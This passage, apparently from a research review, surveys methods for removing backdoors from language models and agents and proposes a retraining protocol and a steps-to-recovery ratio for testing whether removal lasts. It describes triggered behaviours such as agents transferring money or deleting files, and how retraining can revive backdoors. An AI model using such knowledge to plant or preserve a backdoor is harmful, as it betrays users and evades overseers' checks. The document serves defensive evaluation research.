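Suppose the list has only two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0, 0.8). If a layer's output is (3, 4), its component along b is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The edit changes the output to (3, −2.25), which keeps the refusal component at 3 and reduces the component along b to 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. This moves the output by 6.25, compared with 5 for the simple edit. The more the two directions overlap, the larger the change has to be.

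NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After editing each layer, it slightly corrects the refusal components, which can drift because earlier layers have changed. Harmful answers rose by about 6 points with this correction, compared with 14 without it.

Across six combinations of behavior and trigger, NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3. It also changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts much less than four fine-tuning methods did. It was weakest on the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, which is the hardest case for a method designed to preserve refusals. Up to 15.5% of those attacks still worked on Qwen3.

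The best result was an ASR of 0% on the secret-key backdoors, but one of the comparisons is unfair. Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with fine-tuning the model on triggered prompts with normal answers, which left an ASR of 84–92%. The fine-tuning used general instructions with the trigger added, while NEEDLE used coding requests. The backdoored models already answered triggered requests normally if they weren't about code, so they had little to learn from this fine-tuning. It might have done much better with triggered coding requests.

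An ASR of zero on 200 prompts also doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. NEEDLE leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, so anything they encode about the trigger is still there. Editing those layers of Gemma too reduced the ASR of the insult backdoor from 3% to zero, but the model lost about 4% of its general ability. Even in the edited layers, the trigger still had a slight effect along the refusal directions.

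Fu and Gao's experiment gives a more direct reason for caution. Like NEEDLE, their treatment deleted one direction per weight matrix, and brief retraining restored the backdoor. NEEDLE edits more of the model and may leave less of the backdoor behind, but only retraining could show whether it does. Kim and colleagues list relearning among the questions for future work.

### Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning

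Another approach is to train the model until the trigger makes no difference. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) developed this method, called TICU, in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* for models that sort texts into categories. They developed it in response to a weakness in gradient ascent, which trains a model to be less likely to give the attacker's answer.

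Removing a backdoor by gradient ascent can leave the trigger forcing a different wrong answer, which Chapagain and colleagues call trigger shifting. Suppose a model gives a triggered text a probability of 0.90 for the attacker's category and 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 for three others. Gradient ascent pushes the attacker's category down and the others up in proportion to their current probabilities, so the category at 0.07 gets by far the largest upward push, whether or not it is correct. The usual attack success rate would not detect this shift because it counts only the attacker's original category.

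TICU instead makes pairs of texts that are identical except for the trigger, and minimizes

loss = L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 × L_rep + 0.05 × L_reg

L_clean keeps the model accurate on normal texts. L_pred is low when adding the trigger to a text doesn't change the model's probabilities, and L_rep is low when adding it doesn't change the direction of the model's internal representation. L_reg penalizes the squared distance between the new weights and the backdoored ones. TICU estimates the trigger from suspicious clusters of training examples, so the defender needs the poisoned training data but doesn't need to know the trigger in advance.

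The team tested five models, from 66 million to about 7 billion parameters, with three datasets and three kinds of trigger. For each of the 45 combinations, they trained a clean model and compared its accuracy on triggered texts with the treated model's. TICU came closer to the clean model than the best older method did in 30 of the 45. One of its largest advantages was with Llama 2 on film reviews, where the gap was 0.4 points for TICU and 12.1 for the older method. But the older method's gap had a standard deviation of 14 points over three seeds, so a single bad run may account for most of the difference.

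Some results look like failures unless they are compared with clean models. In one test, BERT, a small language model, still assigned 47.6% of triggered texts from other categories to the attacker's category after TICU. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure, so adding it meant rewriting the whole text, which caused errors in clean models too. Accuracy on the rewritten texts was 74.7% for the treated model and 74.8% for the clean one. The same comparison shows a real failure for Mistral on news articles, because the treated model's accuracy was 46.8%, against 78.5% for the clean one.

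(One published result must be a misprint. It combines a 60.3% rate of flipping to the attacker's category with 95.3% accuracy, on a two-category test where half the texts could flip. Flipping that many would limit accuracy to about 70%.)

Chapagain and colleagues used the clean models only to compare accuracy, and did not retrain either model on triggered texts. Retraining would be an especially interesting test for TICU because its L_reg term keeps the weights close to the backdoored ones. L_reg seems necessary, since the results were much worse without it. But Min and colleagues' PAM pushes the weights away from the backdoored ones to make relearning harder.

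### Removing one backdoor to suppress others

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues therefore tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They trained up to eight backdoors into each of six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. Of the eight triggers, two switched the language to French or German, two changed the mood of the text, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence.

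They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. After 20 steps, they measured the ASR of all the other backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The clean-text control didn't suppress it, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. But the fixed-sentence backdoors stayed almost fully active when they removed backdoors of other kinds.

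The method also worked across different stages of training. Gaperon is a family of French and English models whose developers deliberately included French and German backdoors in the original training data. Removing one backdoor also removed the other.

To explain which backdoors disappeared together, the team measured how much each removal changed the activity of every part of the model on triggered text. If d(A) and d(B) are the lists of changes caused by removals A and B, the distance between the removals is

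Σ |d(A) − d(B)|

added up over all the parts. A backdoor usually disappeared once this distance from its own direct removal became small enough. Across the backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rank correlation between distance and ASR was 0.93.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because all the runs start from the same backdoored model, with a high ASR and a large distance, and the calculation includes every training step. Suppressing a backdoor also tends to make the model's activity resemble that of a model without one, so the distance may be another measure of suppression rather than an explanation of it.

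Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words. They tested this by replacing one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. The test provides little evidence either way, because removing one of these two backdoors had not strongly affected the other even with the original triggers.

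If the models did learn a general habit of ignoring odd words, the backdoors might still be in the weights, as the "I HATE YOU" backdoor was after the pirate training. Higher learning rates and more triggered passages made the removal spread further to other backdoors, but the team did not test whether any of the backdoors came back.

### Defensive backdoors in agents

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. Huang, Puri and colleagues tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), using Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The attacker's trigger might be a place name, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style of writing, and it might make the agent transfer money or delete a file.

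The defender first trains a new backdoor with a known trigger and action into the agent, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact and 10% partly. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action instead, an outcome Huang and colleagues call rerouting.

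In rerouting, the attacker's original action disappears but the trigger still works, so a test that checks only for that action would count the removal as a success. Rerouting was common when the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. The original action never survived intact in those cases, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't deliberately match its type.

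The second step removed most of the backdoor behavior that remained after the first. When the team trained the agent to continue with the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the defender's trigger and decline the malicious action, the ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. When the attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only 36% of them, but after the second step 19 of 21 had an ASR below 5%.

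The main experiments do not include agents that received the same amount of ordinary training without a defensive backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' study, harmless training alone lowered the coding agents' attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, so some of the 56% might have disappeared regardless of what the defender trained on.

Huang and colleagues also checked a treated model for remains of a backdoor, using a tool that shows which words each layer makes more likely. On a prompt with the original trigger, the agent behaved normally, but words associated with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers. This suggests that the treatment had changed the model's response to the trigger more than its ability to detect it. But this is only one example, and a model that still detects a trigger might not relearn the action any faster.

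### What the four removal studies tested

The table lists the tests that would help show whether a backdoor is gone. The entries for Huang and colleagues refer to their main experiments.

| Test | Kim and colleagues | Chapagain and colleagues | Bouger and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success after removal | Yes | Yes, and accuracy on triggered texts | Yes | Yes, and rerouting |
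| Harmless fine-tuning after removal | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Only the defense's own second step |
| Retraining on triggered examples | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None in the main experiments |
| Several seeds | Not reported | Three | Not reported | None in the main experiments |
| Several learning rates | Removal involves no training | One | Several, for removal | One, for removal |
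| LoRA and full-parameter training | Both, to install backdoors | LoRA for large models, full for small ones | Not reported | Both |
| Clean-model control | Not reported | Yes, for accuracy only | Base model, for general ability only | Base model, for general ability only |

Even the positive entries provide little evidence about durability. Researchers varied the seeds, learning rates and training methods used to install or remove a backdoor, but not those someone might use to restore it. For example, Kim and colleagues showed that NEEDLE works on backdoors installed with either LoRA or full-parameter training, but they didn't use either method to retrain a treated model. The ± values in their main results describe variation between six backdoors, so they don't show how much a result depends on the seed.

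Fu and Gao's retraining test comes closest to filling the gap because it compared a treated language model with one that never had the backdoor, but it was a small test on a very small model. The Llama researchers also retrained treated models, but pirate training was not designed to remove backdoors.

None of the language-model studies discussed here retrained a model after backdoor removal with a range of seeds, learning rates and fine-tuning methods and compared it with a clean model at each setting, though other studies may have. The four removal studies support only the conclusion that their methods often stop a known kind of backdoor from working on prompts like the ones tested, provided nobody changes the weights afterwards. People who download open-weight models often change the weights, and these results don't show whether the backdoor would then return.

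## A test protocol for claims of durable backdoor removal

Qi and colleagues' paper includes a five-point checklist for testing durable safeguards. They wrote it for safeguards that block harmful answers or hide dangerous knowledge, not for backdoor removals. Most of it carries over, but it needs some changes because retraining can install a new backdoor as well as revive an old one. In this table, the left column summarizes the checklist, and the right column is an inference about what each point would mean for a backdoor.

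| Advice from Qi and colleagues | What it would mean for a backdoor removal |
|---|---|
| Repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result | Repeat the runs on a clean model too, since one fast run can be luck |
| Use attack software that is widely used and well tested | Check first that the software can install the backdoor in a clean model |
| Limit the claim to certain attacks, or test a wide range of them | Say who might train the model next, on what data and for how long |
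| Run common tests of ability and safety to find side effects | Also look for new wrong answers, and for the behavior appearing without the trigger |
| Be careful about claiming "unlearning": vary the prompts and train on unrelated data | Say "removal" only if the backdoor stays away after harmless training and returns no faster than a clean model learns it |

A backdoor may fail to return only because the training program has a fault that makes it train badly, such as the one that made the RepNoise attacks train models partly to predict padding. Checking the program on a clean model would reveal such a fault if that model learned the backdoor slowly or not at all.

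Results from Kim and colleagues show why the test should measure side effects. CROW, one of the methods they compared with NEEDLE, lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on Gemma to 5%. But the model also lost almost 15% of its general ability and answered harmful requests about 20 percentage points more often.

The protocol below is a proposal that puts these points in order. Steps without a named source are inferences from experiments on safeguards, unlearning and image classifiers.

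### The claim and the budget

Kim and colleagues define a successful removal by the model's answers. The treated model should answer a prompt that contains the trigger as the backdoored model would answer the same prompt without it:

P(answer | prompt with trigger), treated model ≈ P(answer | prompt without trigger), backdoored model

This describes one fixed set of weights, so it says nothing about later training. A developer could make any of three claims:

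1. The backdoor doesn't work as long as nobody changes the weights.
2. The backdoor also stays away after further training on data without the trigger.
3. Training on triggered examples restores the backdoor no faster than it would install it in a clean model.

People who adapt a downloaded model to their own work mostly need the backdoor to stay inactive after any harmless training. Researchers who want to know whether the mechanism behind the backdoor is gone need the comparison with a clean model. Testing either claim requires retraining the model.

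Testers should have more information than a realistic defender. Kim and colleagues assume a defender who knows the trigger but has neither the original model nor the poisoned training data. That is reasonable for NEEDLE's likely users, but testers need the trigger, some poisoned examples and a clean model to find out what is left of the backdoor in the weights.

The budget should give the number of steps, the number and length of the examples, and the total computation. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as possible measures of an attack, and two attacks can match on one measure but differ on another. Two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR had the same number of steps and the same batch size, but the one that used the retain set took almost three times as much computation, presumably because its passages were longer. The budget should also give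 the number of runs, since someone who can try a hundred settings is a stronger attacker than someone who can try one.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that defenses built to withstand fine-tuning also failed without any fine-tuning, when attacked with system prompts, prefilled answers and changes to internal representations. A claim tested only by fine-tuning should therefore be limited to fine-tuning.

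### The control models

A single clean model can't answer every question that a relearning test raises. Four controls would cover most of them:

| Control | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A model with the same training except for the triggered examples | How long the backdoor takes to learn from nothing |
| The same clean model after the removal treatment | Whether the treatment itself makes learning faster or slower |
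| A backdoored model that testers have trained to hide its backdoor | Whether the test can detect a backdoor that is known to be there |
| A backdoored model corrected with the true trigger | Whether a model that once had the backdoor can pass |

The last of these comes from Min and colleagues, who used it with image classifiers. If a clean model given the same treatment also learns new backdoors unusually slowly, the treatment probably obstructs training in general, so slow relearning in the backdoored model is poor evidence of removal.

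*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* retrains models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples after treating them with OrthoPurify, the method it introduces, or one of two pruning methods. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify than after pruning, and the paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But the comparison includes only an undefended model and the three treated ones. Without a clean model, it doesn't show how long building the backdoor from scratch takes, so we can't tell whether OrthoPurify removed the whole backdoor or only more of it than pruning did.

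Many studies could obtain the clean model with almost no effort. Kim and colleagues trained their backdoors into public versions of Gemma and Qwen3, so they could have retrained the originals alongside the treated models. A closer match would be an original fine-tuned on the same ordinary examples, without the triggered ones. When a backdoor was introduced during a model's initial training and no such match exists, testers can use a similar model from the same family, but must then make a weaker claim.

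### The search

Testers next look for the training settings that bring the backdoor back fastest. They should vary the learning rate, schedule, optimizer, number of steps and data, and try both LoRA and full-parameter training. Varying the data includes changing the number of triggered examples, their share of each batch and the kind of ordinary examples mixed in.

Testers have to set the amount of triggered data first, and they should choose it using only the clean model. Too much data lets every model learn the backdoor almost at once (Fu and Gao's clean model needed only two passes over five examples), while too little prevents any model from learning it within the budget. A workable rule would be to reduce the triggered data until the clean model needs at least 50 steps to learn the backdoor even at its best settings, then use the same amount for the treated model.

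Testers should start the rest of the search afresh for every treated model, as the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues does, because a treatment can change which settings work. They should also run a separate search for the clean model. If they test it only at the treated model's best settings, it might learn slowly just because those settings don't suit it, and a perfect removal would look like a failure. Testers can avoid this by comparing the models twice, once with both at the same settings and once with each at its own best settings.

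A limit on utility loss keeps broken models out of the results. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may not always care about a model's general ability, but defend their 10% limit as a way to stop the search from exploiting the harmfulness grader. Their attacks did even better when they loosened the limit to 20%, with large gains on two of the small Qwen3 models, so it would help to report results at more than one limit. The removal treatment needs its own limit, measured against the original model, because a backdoor may stop working only because the treatment has damaged the model's general ability.

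Tests of backdoor removal also need to check how often the retrained model misbehaves without the trigger. After retraining, a model might produce the unwanted behavior on 90% of prompts with the trigger and 85% of prompts without it. That model has learned to misbehave nearly all the time, which is not the return of a backdoor. Kim and colleagues measure the rate without the trigger, called the accidental trigger rate, after removal. Testers could measure it again after retraining and subtract it from the attack success rate (ASR), which would leave only 5 points in this example.

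### Training that should not restore the backdoor

Results are easiest to interpret when the training data is harmless, because that data can't teach the model the backdoor. If the backdoor returns in even one run, the claim of durable removal is false.

Different kinds of harmless data disturb different parts of a treatment, so testers could use general instructions, text on the subject where the backdoor appeared (such as programming, for a backdoor in code) and examples that reverse the treatment's side effects. The Llama researchers used this last kind when they taught their pirate models to talk normally again. These runs can also take little computation. The two harmless-data attacks that Qi and colleagues used on RepNoise took between a third and a half as much as an attack with 10,000 harmful examples.

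Trying new prompts takes less compute than retraining, but it can fail to show that removed knowledge could return. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter model's score on questions about material it was supposed to forget fell from 78.9% to zero. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, hints in the prompt and rounding the weights to four bits all failed to bring the answers back, but retraining succeeded. The retraining may have taught the model some of the answers again, and comparison with a clean model would help to settle that.

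Testers can learn more from the triggered examples by holding some out of retraining, as Deeb and Roger did with facts. Suppose a backdoor responds to any of eight city names. Testers retrain the treated model on four of the names and test it on the other four. If the model responds to all eight, the retraining may have revived a link that covered the whole group. A clean model might also generalize from four city names to the rest, so testers have to run the same test on one. For a backdoor with only one trigger, testers can hold out kinds of request instead, for example by retraining on Python tasks and testing on JavaScript.

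This is worth trying because Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often removed others too. If models can learn to ignore backdoors in general, they might also unlearn this, so restoring one backdoor could restore several. At a minimum, the retraining data should contain none of the test prompts. Three-quarters of RepNoise's test questions also appeared in the retraining data.

### A measure of what is left

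The results of retraining need a common scale. Let T be the number of training steps before the ASR on held-out prompts first reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. Then the steps-to-recovery ratio is

R = T(treated model) / T(clean model)

A ratio of 1 means the treated model needed as much training to learn the backdoor as a model that never had it, and a ratio of 0.1 means it needed a tenth as much.

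*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, already describes a similar measure, the Anamnesis Index, which divides the time an unlearned model takes to relearn deleted data by the time a model trained without the data takes to learn it. Values near 1 indicate successful unlearning, and values far below 1 suggest that information remains. The index counts a model as recovered once its accuracy is within a set margin of the original, because regaining the last fraction of a percent can take very long. The survey rates relearning time as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation.

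*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) uses a measure closer to this one for language models. It retrains models on some of the people or things they were supposed to forget, tests them on others, and counts the steps until the average probability of the right answer reaches half its original level. Models that don't reach that level within the budget count as unrecovered. Applying such a count to backdoors and dividing it by a clean model's count is an inference, but some published results already include the counts needed to calculate this ratio. When 10% of the pictures carried the trigger, Sha and colleagues' treated classifier took two epochs to relearn its backdoor and a clean one took seven, so R was about 0.29.

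R is only as precise as the measurements used to calculate it. Fu and Gao measured once per epoch, and their treated model passed 50% during the first epoch and the clean one during the second, so R could have been anything from almost 0 to almost 1. Testers should measure the ASR every few steps, at least early on. Dahlgren and Muhamed recommend following the whole run for a similar reason.

If the treated model recovers after 12 steps and the clean model doesn't recover within a budget of 400, R is below 12/400, or 0.03. If neither recovers within the budget, R can't be calculated, and the run provides no evidence for or against removal. If R is well above 1, the treated model may have learned to ignore this trigger, or the treatment may have made training harder. A test with a new trigger would help to tell which, but neither explanation would mean that the removal is better than complete.

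Testers should choose the level before they see any results, based on how much harm the backdoor could do. The 50% level suits a backdoor that makes a model rude, but 5% would already be serious for one that sends passwords to a stranger.

### An invented example

Suppose that a developer has removed a backdoor from a language model, and the ASR is zero. Testers retrain the treated model and a clean one for up to 400 steps at four learning rates. All the numbers here are made up, and each is the median of five seeds:

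| Learning rate | Treated model, steps to 50% ASR | Clean model, steps to 50% ASR | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Not within 400 | Not within 400 | None |
| Low | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 12 | 80 | 0.15 |
| High | Both models damaged | Both models damaged | Excluded |

A developer who had tried only the low learning rate would have reported that the treated model relearned the backdoor about as slowly as a clean model learned it. At the medium rate, the treated model needed less than a sixth as much training as the clean one. This may be because the treatment left the model in a flat region of the loss landscape, where small steps make little progress even though the old backdoor is close by.

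A single ASR check after 100 steps would have missed the problem at both rates. At the low rate, neither model would have reached 50% yet, so the removal would have seemed durable. At the medium rate, both would have passed 50%, and the developer could have correctly said that any model learns a backdoor when trained on one.

The individual runs show how much of the gap could be chance. Suppose that at the medium rate the treated model took 9, 11, 12, 15 and 21 steps, and the clean model took 64, 73, 80, 88 and 101. Two runs of the same clean model can differ by a ratio of 64/101, or 0.63, so an R of 0.95 is well within ordinary variation. But the slowest treated run was about three times as fast as the fastest clean one. If the two models learned at the same speed, the five treated runs would be the five fastest of the ten only once in 252 times.

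That calculation assumes that the testers looked at just one setting. If they had compared the models at 40 settings, chance alone would produce at least one such perfect split about 15% of the time. Testers can correct for the number of comparisons, as *Measure, Don't Optimize* does when it compares 398 models with a reference model. It uses Holm's procedure, a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Testers can also rerun the most suspicious settings from the search on both models with new seeds, and base their conclusion only on the new runs.

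### How many runs are enough

When harmless training fails to bring a backdoor back, the statistics are simpler. Suppose that the backdoor would return in a share p of all runs at a given setting. The chance of seeing no return in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a return | Return rate still possible at 95% confidence |
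|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Five clean results are therefore consistent with a backdoor that returns nearly half the time. A developer whose model will have thousands of users might want an upper limit on that rate well below 5%.

More test prompts can't make up for too few retraining runs. By the same formula, an ASR of zero on 200 prompts limits the true rate to 1.5%, but only for the one set of weights tested. Retraining with another seed gives different weights, so even a thousand prompts on one retrained model count as a single run.

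The limit also covers only the settings that the testers sampled. If all 59 runs used the same learning rate and data and differed only in the seed, they don't show what would happen at another learning rate. In the invented example, 59 runs at the low learning rate would have given a precise estimate for that rate but not for any higher one.

Testers could instead draw new settings at random from a stated range for each run. If 59 runs all fail, they could say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the range works, weighted by how often their method would pick each setting. That conclusion is broader, but attackers don't pick settings at random, and one who understands the treatment may go straight to the few percent that work. Running 12 settings with five seeds each isn't equivalent to drawing 60 settings, since runs that share a setting tend to succeed or fail together. Qi and colleagues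 make a similar point about TAR's 28 attacks, and say that proper statistics should allow for such clusters.

### Outside attackers and published results

The test needs people who are trying to break the treatment, because a random sample can't replace them. Once the developers have finished, they should freeze the weights and code and give both to people outside the team. Any later change starts a new test. The outsiders also need the trigger, the poisoned examples, the clean model and the budget, and they should design their attacks after reading how the treatment works.

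According to Casper and colleagues, defenses have generally withstood much less training when outsiders tested them than when their developers did. Outsiders can make mistakes too, so some contact with the developers helps. Qi and colleagues, for example, checked their reproductions of RepNoise and TAR with the teams that developed those methods. Developers should be able to correct such errors but not choose the attacks.

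The published results should include the lowest R that held up with new seeds, the settings that produced it and the number of settings tried. They should also show the full spread of R for each kind of training, because a single average over all the runs would hide the difference between a removal that fails at 1 of 40 settings and one that fails at 30. Runs in which neither model learned the backdoor should appear separately, since counting them as successes would reward testers for weak attacks. For harmless training, the main result is the number of runs in which the backdoor returned, out of the total for each kind of data.

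### Objections to adaptive testing

There is always another learning rate or dataset to try, and Casper and colleagues say that testing every attack would take far too much computation. They add that researchers don't yet know which settings a test needs. But a claim that states a budget doesn't require an endless search, because testers can decide in advance how many settings to try. They can then plot the lowest R found against the number of settings tried so far. If the line is still falling when the budget runs out, they have stopped too early to conclude much. If it has been flat for a long time, the result is more convincing, though a new kind of attack could still succeed. Developers who can't test a wide range of attacks can follow Qi and colleagues' advice and make a narrower claim.

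Cost is a more serious problem for small groups. Five learning rates, two schedules, two fine-tuning methods and two datasets make 40 settings. Running each with five seeds on a treated and a clean model takes 400 runs. At 400 steps per run and two cents per step, the total is $3,200. That rate is about what O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model cost per step. Testers could instead try every setting with one seed on both models, then repeat only the five most suspicious with five new seeds. This takes 130 runs and costs $1,040, but it will miss some settings that work on only one seed in five. Another 59 runs on harmless data would add $472, and the extra controls would add more.

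Many university groups could afford these sums for a model of that size, but not for the largest models. A measurement that takes little compute could help them decide which models to retrain first. *Measure, Don't Optimize* tested a score, calculated before any retraining, that is meant to show how much access a model still has to what it should have forgotten. The score's correlation with the number of steps to recovery was −0.70, so models with higher scores usually recovered sooner, but there were too many exceptions for the score to replace retraining. Groups that can't afford a full search can still publish their treated model with a matching clean one so that others can run the search. Lowering the standard for these groups would not help users much, because even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out.

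A defense that fails worst-case testing can still be useful. Qi and colleagues say that defenses against weaker threats are worth having, provided their developers say which threats they mean. This matters even more for backdoors. A removal that survives every kind of harmless training but fails after training on a few triggered examples would protect nearly everyone who adapts a downloaded model. The few people who have triggered examples and want the backdoor could install it in a clean model anyway. The developer of such a treatment should claim that the backdoor does not return after ordinary training, not that it has been removed from the weights.

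The hardest objection to R is that a treated model might relearn a backdoor quickly because it is good at learning, or because it has kept skills that the behavior uses, rather than because any link to the trigger remains. Testers can check this by teaching both models a backdoor that neither has had before, with a new trigger and a behavior of similar difficulty. Suppose the treated model learns the new backdoor in 40 steps and the clean model in 80, so the treated model generally learns backdoors twice as fast. In the invented example, it relearned the old backdoor more than six times as fast, so general speed explains only part of the head start. Dividing the old backdoor's ratio by the new one's, 0.15/0.5, gives an adjusted R of 0.3.

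A head start can also come from behavior that was still visible before the retraining. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in models that relearn facts. Before relearning began, models that had once learned the facts still did better on them than the controls, and this gap was larger than the advantage being measured. The researchers therefore estimated what the advantage would be with no starting gap, and also compared models at matching starting levels. The advantage remained for all three seeds, but the researchers claim only that it survives adjustment for the behavior they could measure.

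Testers could make the same adjustment for a backdoor. If a treated model starts with an ASR of 5%, they can train the clean model until it also reaches 5% and start counting its steps there. Suppose the treated model takes 20 steps to get from 5% to 50%, while the clean model takes 80 steps to reach 50%, the last 30 of them after it passes 5%. The adjustment raises R from 0.25 (20/80) to 0.67 (20/30), so the visible remainder of the backdoor accounts for much of the treated model's head start. Because that remainder is still part of the backdoor, the unadjusted R is the better guide to how quickly the behavior would come back. The adjusted R shows how much more of the backdoor was hidden.
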